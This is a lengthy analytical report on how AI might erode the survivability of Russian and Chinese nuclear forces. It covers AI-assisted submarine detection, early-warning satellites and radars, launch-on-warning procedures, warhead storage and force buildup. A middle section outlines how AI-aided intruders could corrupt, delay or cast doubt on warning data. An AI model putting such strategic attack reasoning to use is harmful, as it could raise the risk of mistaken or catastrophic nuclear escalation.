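James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, gave Congress a less confident view in 2018. He said Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun, so the US Navy had to follow each one whenever it went on patrol. That is manageable with only one or two on patrol at a time. Western officials have said privately that the United States, Japan, Australia and Britain already try to track them. China usually sends warships and aircraft with its missile submarines in the South China Sea, presumably to make them harder to follow.

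China's next class, the Type 096, could close most of the gap with Russia's submarines. Some experts think it could be as quiet as a Borei, and in 2024 the *Financial Times* cited American naval researchers who said Russia was helping China with quieter propulsion. The Pentagon expects the Type 096 to carry a longer-range missile that can hold several warheads. That missile might let China fire at the continental United States from the South China Sea. Construction had not begun as of the Pentagon's 2024 report.

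### What AI could add to the hunt

The most promising use of AI for detecting submarines is processing sound. Neural networks can learn to distinguish the sound of a submarine's machinery from the noise of waves, ships and marine life. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, assessed the technologies most often expected to expose submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection. Sanchez judged the improvement incremental.

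A moderate gain in detection range would not be enough. If better software doubled the range, the 180-day search would still take 90 days. Extending the range from 10 kilometres to 170 would mean detecting a sound about 300 times fainter, again assuming that sound weakens with the square of distance. Background noise limits how far the range can be extended, because a program sensitive enough to catch every faint signal also reports many that aren't there. In a search of a large sea, the program must decide whether a signal is present thousands or millions of times an hour. Stefanick notes that the neural networks in published studies still perform worse when the signal is weak compared with the noise.

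Local conditions can also outweigh the improvement. On the slope east of Hainan, the amount of sound lost in the water can change by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000, with a small change in direction. That is as large as the whole improvement the attacker needs. AI could map these effects and show a hunter where to listen, but it would need measurements from inside the bastion, which the defender can collect every day.

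#### Merging the readings

Several weak sensors can be more useful together. If a sonar and a magnetic sensor each give a false alarm once in a thousand readings, for unrelated reasons, both will give one at the same time only once in a million. But the attacker has to get both sensors near the submarine. An ordinary magnetic sensor can detect a submarine at about a kilometre. The signal weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting one at 6 kilometres, as some people claim quantum sensors can, requires a sensor about 216 times as sensitive as the ordinary one.

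Merging sensor data works best when a computer receives the raw recordings from every sensor, because faint traces that mean nothing alone may form a track together. But raw recordings are large, and seawater blocks most radio signals. The defender can send the recordings through seabed cables. An attacker's hidden sensors would have to surface or transmit by sound, and either could reveal them. Tracking programs also have a mathematical limit. Above a certain density of false alarms, they can lose their targets even with unlimited computing power, so the defender can try to exceed that density with decoys and jamming.

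#### Underwater drones

The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that thousands of hard-to-detect drones could one day expose even American missile submarines. AI would help the drones most with navigation and decisions, because far from shore they have to cope with currents, fishing nets and unexpected contacts without a crew.

Energy and communication are harder to improve with software. A Chinese study of a large drone with a new fuel system calculated a range of 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h, or about 12 days of travel. Following one submarine for a two-month patrol would take at least five of these drones in succession, and each would have to be close by when its turn came. Stefanick estimates that covering 10 million square kilometres of open ocean would take about 100,000 drones if they could signal to each other over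 10 kilometres. By the same method, a 3-million-square-kilometre bastion would need about 30,000 and the Bohai about 1,000.

An attacker therefore needs far fewer drones to search a bastion, which is a weakness of hiding in a small sea. If AI-assisted engineering cut the cost of hardware tenfold, as Pimpale expects, 30,000 drones might become affordable. But the drones would still have to signal to each other in waters full of the defender's sensors, and Stefanick thinks a submarine could probably detect even a signal meant to carry only 10 kilometres.

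#### Radar and lasers from above

A moving submarine disturbs the water above it, and satellite radar can sometimes detect the pattern on the surface. The Soviet Union and the United States studied this method for decades. The pattern fades quickly if the submarine is slow or deep or the wind is strong, and missile submarines on patrol can usually move slowly. AI may be better than people at spotting faint wakes, but Stefanick found no evidence that radar could reliably track a slow, deep submarine from space. Lasers can penetrate a little way below the surface, but clouds block them, and cloud covers the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 percent of the time.

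Radar would be most likely to detect submarines in shallow water. This would put a Chinese submarine at greater risk if it had moved to the Bohai to get within range of its targets, although the wakes of the many ships there would provide some cover. China could also use radar on its own aircraft and drones to look for American attack submarines in the same waters.

### Who benefits from better sensors

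Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for 20 years and beyond, mainly because new sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than in a distant enemy's bastion. Each country would therefore be able to use the sensors to find intruders before its enemy could use them to find its missile submarines. AI would also help detect intruders, because it can learn the normal background noise around fixed seabed sensors.

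Both countries are investing along these lines. Russia has developed a seabed listening system called Harmony. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China was partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a planned Chinese sensor network with five layers, from the seabed to space. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time during an anti-submarine exercise near Vladivostok. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Intelligentized Naval Mines and U.S. Subsea Access in the Paracel Islands* (2026) discusses mines that would use AI to choose their targets near the Paracels, which Chinese submarines pass on their way from Hainan. These mines are still only a concept.

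Other forecasts are much less favourable to submarines. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2020) describes an Australian study of technology over the following 30 years, which concluded that missile submarines would probably lose their advantages. Asia Times reports a prediction that AI could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, and mentions Chinese articles that say an AI-assisted system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, replied that such a system would require several connected layers of sensors and probably a great deal of data on how each target sounds. A country could build this system much more easily near its own coast than near another country's, so even the Chinese claim fits Stefanick's argument.

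Stefanick's case is strongest for boats that have already reached a defended bastion. It applies less to a surprise attack in peacetime, when most boats are in port and American submarines may already be trailing the rest. He agrees that continuous trailing from peacetime is the attacker's most plausible option. The Belfer Center's summary of Sanchez is similarly limited, since its claim that no new technology soon threatens missile submarines covers only those that are "currently survivable". Russia's Boreis at sea probably meet that condition, but China's older Type 094s may not.

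### What transparent seas would cost each country

In the earlier example, 1 percent of the warheads on missile trucks and 5 percent of those on submarines survived an attack. Submarines carried 35 of Russia's roughly 41 surviving warheads, but only three or four of the five or six that a fully readied China had left. If the attacker could also find and destroy every submarine, Russia would have about six warheads left and China about two.

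If submarines could no longer hide, Russia would therefore fall from well above the ten-warhead threshold to below it, while China would be below it either way. China's boats are still likely to become vulnerable first, because they are louder, fewer of them are at sea, and they must travel far to get within range. An attacker that could find only China's boats would gain little, since nearly all of China's long-range warheads are on land. Russia's boats would become vulnerable later, but they are the part of its force most likely to survive a surprise attack.

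## Early warning, readiness and the order to launch

If missiles stay in their silos while two American warheads arrive at each one, about 4 percent of the warheads inside survive. Launch on warning, which means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands, could save nearly all of them. If *p* is the chance of launching in time, the average share of silo warheads that escape is

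*L* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.04

At even odds, an average of 52 percent of the silo warheads would escape. That is about 278 of the 534 warheads that Russia's silo missiles can carry, instead of 21, and about 115 of China's 221, instead of nine.

In any single attack, though, a country saves almost all of its silo missiles or almost none, depending on whether it launches in time. An attacker that wanted 99 percent certainty of avoiding the large salvo would have to reduce *p*, the probability of a timely launch, to 1 percent. To do that, it would need to be nearly sure that the sensors, the leaders or the launch crews would fail.

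### The time available

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to Russia or China. A missile fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away takes about 14 minutes, and one fired from near the coast can arrive in under ten. In that time the defender has to detect the attack, confirm it, decide how to respond, send the order and fire.

Satellites usually detect a launch first, because their infrared sensors can pick up a rocket's exhaust while its engines burn. Ground radars then confirm the attack by tracking the warheads through space. Using both kinds of sensor helps prevent false alarms because they work on different physical principles (Podvig 1994).

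Radar cannot detect objects below the horizon. On a typical 10,000-kilometre path, a radar beside the target can first detect a warhead about 11 minutes before impact. Moving the radar 1,000 kilometres towards the attacker adds about four minutes. The United States gains time from radars in Greenland and Britain, but Russia and China have no allies close to North America where they could put similar radars.

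The time left to decide is the flight time, minus the time until the alert reaches the leaders, minus the time needed to send the order and fire. The table assumes that a satellite alert arrives four minutes after launch, and that sending the order and firing take five minutes in total.

| Attack and source of warning | Flight time | Alert reaches leaders after | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
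| ICBM, seen by satellite | 30 min | 4 min | 21 min |
| ICBM, seen by a radar 1,000 km in front of the target | 30 min | 15 min | 10 min |
| Submarine missile from 4,000 km, seen by satellite | 14 min | 4 min | 5 min |
| Submarine missile from near the coast, seen by satellite | 10 min | 4 min | 1 min |

Satellites therefore help most against ICBMs. Missiles fired from nearby leave the least time to respond, but radar detects them within a few minutes of launch, so satellites add little warning time.

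Russia is most likely to fail at confirming an attack, because its leaders would have little time between a reliable radar track and the first explosion. In a surprise attack, China is most likely to fail at the last step, launching its missiles, because most of them carry no warheads.

### What Russia can see

*Early warning*, a directory of Russian warning and missile-defence systems, lists 15 operational warning radars in 2026 at 11 sites, ten in Russia and one in Belarus. Some entries are doubtful. For example, it is unclear whether an old Soviet radar at Olenegorsk, in the far northwest, still works or whether its replacement has started operating.

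On May 23, 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked the radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia, and appear to have damaged both its radars. Another attack was reported three days later on the radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan, but its results are unclear. The directory lists both stations as operational, although outside observers still did not know in August 2026 whether Armavir had resumed work. American ICBMs would come over the Arctic, so losing Armavir would mainly weaken Russia's ability to detect missiles fired by submarines to the south.

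Russia's warning satellites may be in worse condition than its radars. It has launched six Tundra warning satellites since 2015, and between one and four were still working at the start of 2026. *Current status* counts four as operating in January 2026. Orbital data from late 2025 had suggested that only one was, because the others no longer made the regular course corrections that older Russian warning satellites needed. Other satellite watchers disagreed, because all four had begun drifting west at about the same time in September 2025, which looked like a planned move, and one observer had picked up normal radio signals.

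Four satellites could probably watch every likely launch area continuously, but *Early warning* says reliable detection requires about ten. A shortfall this large would be an emergency for a country that relied on launch on warning, but it matters less to Russia, which designed its launch procedure to work without much warning.

### Why Russia can wait for the first explosions

In the late 1960s a Soviet commission rejected launch on warning and recommended absorbing an attack, then retaliating with whatever survived. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), it rejected launch on warning because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos and Soviet radars could not detect an attack early enough. Satellites, which came later, could independently confirm an attack but could not add to the time for a decision.

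Podvig reconstructs the resulting procedure from memoirs, interviews and a few documents:

1. The warning system raises an alarm and classifies it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
2. The duty officer at the General Staff's command centre sets up a conference call, which probably has to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
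3. If they agree, they use their "nuclear briefcases" to send a preliminary command. This connects the channels that carry a launch order, which in peacetime cannot physically reach the missiles.
4. The command centre waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Russian soil.
5. The leaders send the launch order or decide not to.

The preliminary command does not launch any missiles, so leaders can send it on evidence too weak to justify starting a nuclear war. It also protects against decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders before they can order retaliation. Once leaders have sent the command, a reserve command post may issue the launch order if it detects nuclear explosions and has lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff.

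One way to deliver that order is Perimeter, a set of missiles that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They would fly across Russia and send the launch command directly to the surviving silos, bypassing any damaged headquarters. Podvig finds that the system never operated without a human decision, though Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand" and describe it as automatic. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed letting it issue the order on its own during a crisis, but according to Podvig the leadership did not support the idea.

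One of the reserve posts, deep inside a mountain in the Urals, had been on combat duty since 2017 when several news organisations reported on it in September 2026. Some presented it as the return of the Dead Hand, a system Russia had never switched off. The reports gave no evidence that a recent upgrade had changed the post's purpose.

The procedure suits a country that expects to lose most of its force. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. At the same survival rate, Russia would keep about 30 of its current 198 mobile ICBMs, with up to 84 warheads.

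In the early 1980s the Soviet Union added a faster option, launch from under attack. Leaders would still wait for the first explosions, but would launch while other warheads were in flight. Engineers hardened the missiles and their equipment so that a missile could launch even after a warhead had hit a neighboring silo. This option could save many of the silo missiles that had not yet been hit. To prevent that, an attacker would have to make its warheads land almost simultaneously across Russia.

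#### The 2024 doctrine

Russia's published doctrine now goes further than the old procedure. Kristensen and colleagues list the five conditions in the 2024 version under which Russia might use nuclear weapons:

- It has reliable data on ballistic missiles launched at Russia or its allies.
- An enemy uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies or Russian forces abroad.
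- An enemy disrupts critical state or military sites and so interferes with Russia's ability to retaliate.
- A conventional attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus.
- It has reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons that are crossing its border.

The first and last conditions allow a launch based on warning data alone. Podvig doubts that we can infer much from this about what Russia would do, because a public statement may be meant only to make an attacker less certain. He expects that the basic procedure is still the same, because the geography that led the Soviet Union to wait has not changed.

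The third condition matters most for AI because a cyberattack on Russia's command network could meet it before any missile was launched. The attack on Armavir, six months before Russia published this doctrine, arguably would have met it too. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so the conditions are better evidence of what Russia wants its enemies to fear than of when it would launch.

Russia's silo and submarine missiles carry their warheads in peacetime and can launch within minutes of an order. Russia stores the warheads for its shorter-range weapons separately, much as China does with nearly all of its warheads. According to Kristensen and colleagues, a launch order from Putin needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff, and only those three men are thought to have nuclear briefcases.

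### What China can see

China developed early-warning systems much later than Russia. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China probably launched two more warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, bringing the likely total to five. The satellites reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. China also has several large radars that can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away, and it probably uses them to check the satellites' alerts.

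These satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where each one stays above the same part of the Earth. That puts them beyond the reach of many anti-satellite weapons. The orbiting weapon that China tested in October 2026 was in low orbit, less than about 2,000 kilometres up (Cook, 2026, *How China's space weapons could threaten America*). Cook adds that American officials acknowledged this year that the United States has weapons in space too. Attacking the warning satellites would still be risky, since China could treat their sudden loss as a warning of attack.

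Chinese military writers call the purpose of all this an "early warning counterstrike" (预警反击). The U.S. Department of Defense considers it similar to launch on warning and expects China to keep refining and practising it for the rest of the decade. The best evidence from exercises is the ICBMs that China fired in quick succession in December 2024 and the 2021 drill in which a battalion launched on the spot instead of trying to escape. Neither proves that China could complete the whole sequence from warning to launch. The ICBM launches tested the last step, and the umpires in the drill gave the battalion its warning, so its commander did not have to decide whether a satellite warning was correct.

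### A new posture or an old one

American officials interpret China's silos, satellites and exercises as a move to a launch-on-warning posture. Gorgoń (2026) argues similarly in *Launch on warning* that China's sensors and command chain are better evidence of its changing doctrine than its growing number of warheads, and that the change is worse for stability than the warhead count suggests.

Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, disputes that China has broken with its old strategy. In his reading of Chinese sources, the size and shape of the force have since the 1960s followed leaders' views of who the main adversary was. China built its 1980s force against the Soviet Union, and it now faces the United States.

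Kristensen and colleagues do not think the evidence proves that China has formally changed its policy. China has long planned to arm its silo-based and truck-mounted missiles during a crisis and launch them before an attack could destroy them, and better sensors would also support that plan. The sensors might also guide a future missile-defence system. China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and launching after an enemy has fired but before its warheads land is arguably consistent with that promise.

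Both sides could be right. China's strategy may still be retaliation, even though its equipment gives a future leader an option that no earlier leader had. The equipment matters more to an attacker, which cannot plan a disarming strike assuming that China will keep to an old habit, especially once China has seen the attack coming.

China's hardware gives it little ability to launch on warning in peacetime, whatever its doctrine. A crew whose warhead is stored in a mountain depot could not launch in time, even if a satellite alert arrived in four minutes.

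### Where China keeps its warheads

China keeps most of its warheads at regional depots and at a central, hardened site in the Qinling mountains. The Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party runs the armed forces, controls the warheads. Each missile base has a special unit that stores warheads for its brigades and moves them by road and rail. Kristensen and colleagues report that brigade personnel would probably fit the warheads to missiles on site at the three new silo fields. Other brigades would have theirs fitted at base level.

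China describes its normal alert level as "moderate". That may mean that some units have warheads fitted, or only that warheads are in nearby depots, ready for release. Outside analysts describe six stages between an ordinary day and a launch:

1. standing alert, the day-to-day condition;
2. "Class 3" preparations, in which missile bases speed up their launch preparations and tighten security;
3. "Class 2" preparations, in which the bases and supporting units move to maximum readiness;
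4. "Class 1" preparations, which let designated base commanders launch once they receive a formal order from the Central Military Commission;
5. a preparatory order, which gives precise timing and sends missile trucks to their launch sites;
6. the formal order to launch.

The last two stages resemble Russia's preliminary command and launch order. Russia's missiles are armed even on an ordinary day, and it can send both orders within minutes. China first has to move through the earlier stages and fit its warheads. Outsiders do not know how long this takes, but loading warheads onto trucks or trains, taking them to the missiles and fitting them must take far longer than 30 minutes.

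In peacetime, China's chance *p* of launching an unarmed silo missile on warning is therefore zero, however good its satellites are. China may have only about 34 warheads ready. Once a crisis has lasted long enough for crews to fit the rest, *p* depends on the sensors and the leaders, as it does in Russia. Even a modest chance then matters a lot. If all 221 of China's silo warheads were ready and four in five missiles worked, a 6 percent chance of launching in time would mean an average of more than ten warheads in the air, in addition to any that survived on trucks or submarines.

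| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warning satellites | between one and four working | probably five |
| Long-range missile warheads in peacetime | mounted on silo and submarine missiles | nearly all in storage |
| Silo missiles can launch | within minutes | once crews have fitted their warheads |
| Who orders a launch | the president and one of two co-signers | the Central Military Commission |
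| If the leaders are killed | reserve command posts, Perimeter | nothing similar publicly known |
| Step most likely to fail in a surprise attack | confirmation | launch |
| Step most likely to fail after a long crisis | confirmation | decision |

The last entry for China is the least certain. China has more working satellites than Russia, but its leaders have no known experience of deciding on a launch within minutes. China also has no publicly known way for commanders to retaliate if the Central Military Commission is destroyed before it sends the formal order.

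#### Purges and trust

Storing warheads centrally protects political control, and recent purges have made that control seem more important. Xi Jinping has fired two commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, along with several of their deputies and a top engineer. In 2023 officers from the navy and air force took over the force's senior posts. The purge later reached the Central Military Commission. The U.S. Department of Defense notes that He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, was reportedly detained in March 2025.

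Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make it unlikely that Xi would hand warheads to the military in normal times. That would keep China in its most vulnerable condition for longer, even if its silos and satellites could support a faster launch. A leader who doubts his generals might also delay releasing warheads when a crisis begins, which is when China has most to gain from releasing them. The U.S. Department of Defense expects the purges to harm readiness somewhat in the short term but thinks a less corrupt and better-equipped force could emerge later.

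A missile truck can leave its garrison without a warhead and receive one at a hiding place, but a submarine has to load its warheads before it sails. If China wants a nuclear-armed submarine at sea when a surprise attack comes, it must trust the navy with warheads in peacetime, which the Central Military Commission has historically been reluctant to do. In July 2025 Chinese state television showed a sailor on a missile submarine promising to fire "without hesitation" when ordered, but the broadcast did not establish whether there were warheads on board.

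### How AI could weaken warning

The most direct use of AI against a warning system would be to help an intruder corrupt its data, either by hiding real missiles or by inventing false ones. An attacker planning a disarming strike would want to hide its missiles, and would have to deceive satellites and radars at once, with no chance to rehearse.

An attacker could aim only to cause delay, by jamming links or flooding a command centre with ambiguous signals that its staff have to check. Based on the table of decision times, a five-minute delay would leave 16 of the 21 minutes available after a satellite detected ICBMs, but none of the five minutes available against submarine missiles fired from 4,000 kilometres away. Delay is therefore most useful to an attacker that can fire from close range.

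Doubt about the warning system might be the easiest effect to produce, because the attacker would not have to change any data. Suppose that leaders in a crisis see a 1 percent chance of an attack that week, and that their warning system always detects a real attack and has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting a false one. An alarm would then mean a 91 percent chance of a real attack. If they learn that AI-assisted hackers may have entered the network, and they raise their estimate of a false alarm to 2 percent, the same alarm would mean only a 34 percent chance, and many leaders would hesitate.

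But an attacker could not count on the defender hesitating. Leaders who discovered an intruder in their warning network might conclude that an attack was about to begin and raise the alert level, disperse their forces or strike first. For China, raising the alert level and dispersing would mean fitting warheads and sending out missile trucks, the measures that protect its forces best. An attacker would therefore have to keep the intrusion secret until the last hour, but the intrusion can create doubt only if the defender knows about it.

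Russia is less vulnerable to false data, because it can wait for explosions before ordering a launch. Its weak point is the preliminary command, which gives the reserve posts the authority to act. If hackers or broken satellites kept the leaders from learning of an attack until warheads hit Moscow, the posts might never receive that command. Russia could guard against this by sending it early in a severe crisis, but the missiles would then be one step closer to launch until the crisis ended.

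In peacetime, disrupting China's warning system would gain an attacker very little, because China could not launch most of its warheads anyway. The same attack could be decisive once China had armed its silos. Relying on launch on warning therefore makes a country's warning system a more valuable target for hackers.

### How AI could improve warning

The defender can train software on years of recordings from its own sensors, which an attacker would have to steal. The software could learn to distinguish a missile's exhaust from sunlight on clouds, identify a radar that is beginning to fail, and match faint satellite detections with radar tracks. This would help Russia most, because it has too few satellites and gaps in its radar coverage.

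Software can save only the time that people and computers now spend processing early-warning data. China's satellites take 90 seconds to detect a missile, and the alert arrives within four minutes, so even instant processing would save at most two and a half minutes. Software cannot help Russia's radars detect a warhead that is still below their horizon.

Longer warning would help China far more than Russia. Before an attack, the United States might send more submarines to sea, move aircraft and change the pattern of its military communications. AI could look for these signs in satellite pictures, shipping data and intercepted signals, and might give days of notice instead of minutes. Two days could be enough for China to fit many of its warheads to missiles and hide its missile trucks. Russia could use the time to send more submarines to sea and disperse its own missile trucks, but its silo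 and submarine missiles are already armed.

These signs are also ambiguous, because American forces do many of the same things for exercises. If a system raised the alarm each time, either Chinese crews would become exhausted or leaders would learn to ignore it.

### The risk of launching by mistake

On the night of September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Under the procedure that Podvig describes, the alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command. Leaders would then have waited for explosions, and there would have been none. Popular accounts nevertheless often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. On another occasion, the Soviet missile forces' command centre sent a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division raised its readiness, the others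 recognised the error, and nothing was launched.

A country that launches on warning fires its missiles before explosions can confirm an attack, so it has to rely on its sensors and on their errors being independent. Suppose its satellites and its radars each produce a false warning of a massive attack once in ten years, and each warning lasts ten minutes. If the causes are unrelated, the two false warnings will overlap about once in 2.6 million years. If even one false warning in a hundred comes from a cause that affects both systems, they will overlap about once in a thousand years. An AI program that interprets data from both systems could be such a cause, and so could an intruder in the network that carries the data.

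Time pressure makes this worse, because people who have one minute to check a computer's conclusion will probably accept it. A Carnegie Endowment (2015) article called launch on warning the riskiest option because a malfunction or provocation could trigger a catastrophe, and warned that cyberwarfare had increased the risk of false alerts. Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, urged the American and Russian presidents to give up launch on warning together and stop practising it. Russia has since written the option into its doctrine.

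If AI makes silos, missile trucks and submarines easier to destroy, both countries will have more reason to launch before incoming warheads explode. Russia could do this without changing its hardware. China would first have to start keeping warheads on its missiles. For now, a false alarm could not make China launch most of its arsenal within half an hour. Keeping warheads on missiles would make China less vulnerable to a surprise attack, but it would also remove that protection against false alarms.

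China would also take on this risk with few arrangements for preventing mistakes. It has agreed with Russia to give notice of some missile tests and space launches. It has no regular arrangement of that kind with the United States, and in April 2024 it suspended their arms-control talks. China has affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but human control would not prevent a mistaken launch if the people deciding had only a few minutes and were relying on a false report.

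## How fast each country can adapt

A country's erosion date depends on the force it has today and on how fast it and its attacker each improve. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy expects "windows of vulnerability" if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. His example is the Soviet navy, which between the 1960s and the 1980s was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them.

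Adding warheads also postpones the erosion date. Suppose the attacker halves the leak rate every *H* years while the defender doubles its warheads every *D* years. If *D* is longer than *H*, the number of warheads that get through halves every

1 / (1/*H* − 1/*D*) years.

If *D* is shorter than *H*, the number grows and the erosion date never comes.

China's stockpile has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 now, doubling roughly every 6.4 years. If that growth continued, it would offset most of the progress of an attacker that halved the leak rate every five years, and the number of warheads getting through would halve only every 23 years. It would make almost no difference against an attacker that halved the leak rate every six months, because the number getting through would still halve every six and a half months.

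### China's building programme

China began building its three new silo fields in March 2020. It has since started about 350 silos, roughly one a week, including 30 extra silos for the older DF-5. Kristensen and colleagues cite a CNN investigation that found missile factories and related sites had grown by 21 million square feet, about two square kilometres, since early 2020. The number of DF-26 launchers rose from 18 in 2018 to about 300. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* describes a consultancy's finding that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States.

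China's missile production has not kept up with its silo construction. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon raised its count of Chinese ICBM launchers by 50 but left its count of missiles at 400. Satellite images still show construction at all three silo fields, and Kristensen and colleagues think the fields may be some years from full operation.

China also took a long time to start. According to Zhang, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011 and decided the size of the new force during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016. Construction of the first new silos began in 2020. China can build quickly once it has decided to, but it took up to nine years to go from recognising the threat to starting construction. It saved some time by using warhead designs it had finished before it stopped nuclear testing in 1996.

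#### Warheads and plutonium

China's warhead production seems to have slowed. The Pentagon's estimate of the stockpile passed 400 in 2022, 500 in 2023 and 600 in 2024, but Korda notes that its 2025 report left the figure in the low 600s and mentioned slower production. The Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach 1,000 from 620, China would have to add about 95 a year, twice its average since 2019. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon got its forecast by simply extending the growth from 2019 to 2023. The same trend line once produced a projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035, which the Pentagon has not repeated since 2022.

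China would probably need new plutonium to build far more than 1,000 warheads. It stopped making plutonium for weapons decades ago. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes available for weapons, which Kristensen and colleagues consider enough for roughly 1,000 warheads.

China's most likely new source of plutonium for warheads is the CFR-600, a type of reactor it is building on its southeast coast to generate electricity. A blanket of uranium around the core absorbs stray neutrons and turns partly into very pure plutonium. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues estimate in *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* that one CFR-600 could make 130 to 165 kilograms a year. At three kilograms per warhead, that would make about 43 to 55 warheads a year, close to the average number China has produced annually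 since 2019. The first reactor may be running, but the second was still under construction at the end of 2025.

The Asia Business Daily's *China Expected to Gain Capability to Deploy 2,000 Nuclear Warheads by 2035* reports a much higher forecast. The extra 1,000 warheads would need about three tonnes of plutonium, which two CFR-600 reactors would take 9 to 12 years to make, so 2035 looks early. China could speed this up by mixing the plutonium from the reactors' blankets with less pure plutonium, which would extend the blankets' output by about 75 percent, or by restarting an old military reactor at Guangyuan.

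Schneider argues that a shortage of material cannot explain the recent slowdown, and cites estimates that China has enough for 860 to 3,878 warheads. He is probably right, since even the lowest estimate is well above 620. China may simply not need more warheads until it has missiles to carry them. But the wide range of estimates means that nobody outside China knows when plutonium would start to limit the buildup. Zhang considers plutonium a weaker constraint than people often assume.

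Russia has some influence over how China uses the first CFR-600 because it supplies the reactor's enriched uranium fuel under an agreement that limits the reactor to peaceful use. Albright and colleagues doubt that Russia, which depends on Chinese trade during its war in Ukraine, would enforce that limit.

### Russia's slow replacements

Russia says it has replaced about 90 percent of its Soviet-era ICBMs with newer types, but it has given the same figure since 2023. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the war in Ukraine has taken up factory capacity.

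The Sarmat, the heavy missile that will replace the SS-18, is the best-known example of delay. The Carnegie Endowment reports that early tests planned for 2015 took place in 2017, and that Russia did not put the missile into service in 2018 as planned. The first successful flight came in April 2022. A test in February 2023 probably failed, and another in September 2024 badly damaged the test silo.

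On May 12, 2026, a Sarmat missile reached its target area about 5,700 kilometres away. The Moscow Times' *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (2026) reported that the commander of Russia's missile forces then promised to deploy the first Sarmat regiment by the end of the year. A week earlier, police had reportedly arrested, on corruption charges, the head of the plant that makes the missile.

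The promised deployment of the Sarmat missile may have begun. *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) describes an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute. A June image of a silo at Uzhur, in Siberia, shows a loading vehicle and a crane, which suggests that crews had installed a Sarmat. But the missile has only two known successful flights, while its Soviet predecessor had 20 before deployment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM*. The Sarmat has also failed at least twice, so it would be rash to assume that four in five would work.

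Even a reliable Sarmat missile would add little to the force that survives a first strike, because it will sit in the same known silos as the SS-18. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes, concludes that the Sarmat mainly preserves Russia's existing heavy force. However, its engines burn for less time than the SS-18's, so orbital interceptors would have less time to reach it.

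Other Russian programmes are slow too:

- **Silos.** At Kozelsk, Russia has been loading about two Yars missiles a year. At that rate, replacing the 60 single-warhead Topol-Ms in the silos at Tatishchevo would take 30 years. The missile forces' commander said in December 2025 that the first regiment there was already on duty with Yars, but images from February 2026 show construction only beginning at five silos.
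- **Submarines.** A Borei takes about eight years from the laying of its keel to delivery. The next boat missed its 2025 date, and work on the last two has not started on schedule. Russia plans 12 Boreis in all, counting the eight it has. The other four would replace its five Delta IVs, so the fleet would shrink from 13 boats to 12.
- **Bombers.** Russia wants as many as 50 new Tu-160Ms, but it received two in 2025 instead of the planned four. At two a year, it would need three and a half years to replace the seven bombers that Ukraine destroyed in one day. A new stealthy bomber, the PAK DA, was due to begin official flight tests in February 2026, when its factory was still assembling a prototype for tests on the ground.

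An attacker that halved the leak rate every five years would cut it by two-thirds in the eight years Russia needs to build a submarine.

### What Russia can add from storage

Russia can expand its deployed force much faster by loading stored warheads onto existing launchers than by building new ones. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the force could grow by up to 60 percent now that New START has expired. Their latest count supports an increase of only about 45 percent, because Russia has 810 strategic warheads in storage and 1,796 deployed.

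The table breaks those 810 warheads down by launcher and compares them with China's projected growth. It converts each increase into halvings of the leak rate, as before, and shows how long that increase would delay the country's erosion date if every warhead were equally likely to get through.

| Measure | Time needed | Warheads added | Delay if the leak rate halves every five years | Delay if it halves every six months |
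|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia arms its bombers fully | hours or days | 386 | 1.4 years | 1.7 months |
| Russia fills its submarine missiles | months | 224 | 0.8 years | 1.0 month |
| Russia fills its ICBMs | several years | 200 | 0.8 years | 0.9 months |
| Russia does all three | several years | 810 | 2.7 years | 3.2 months |
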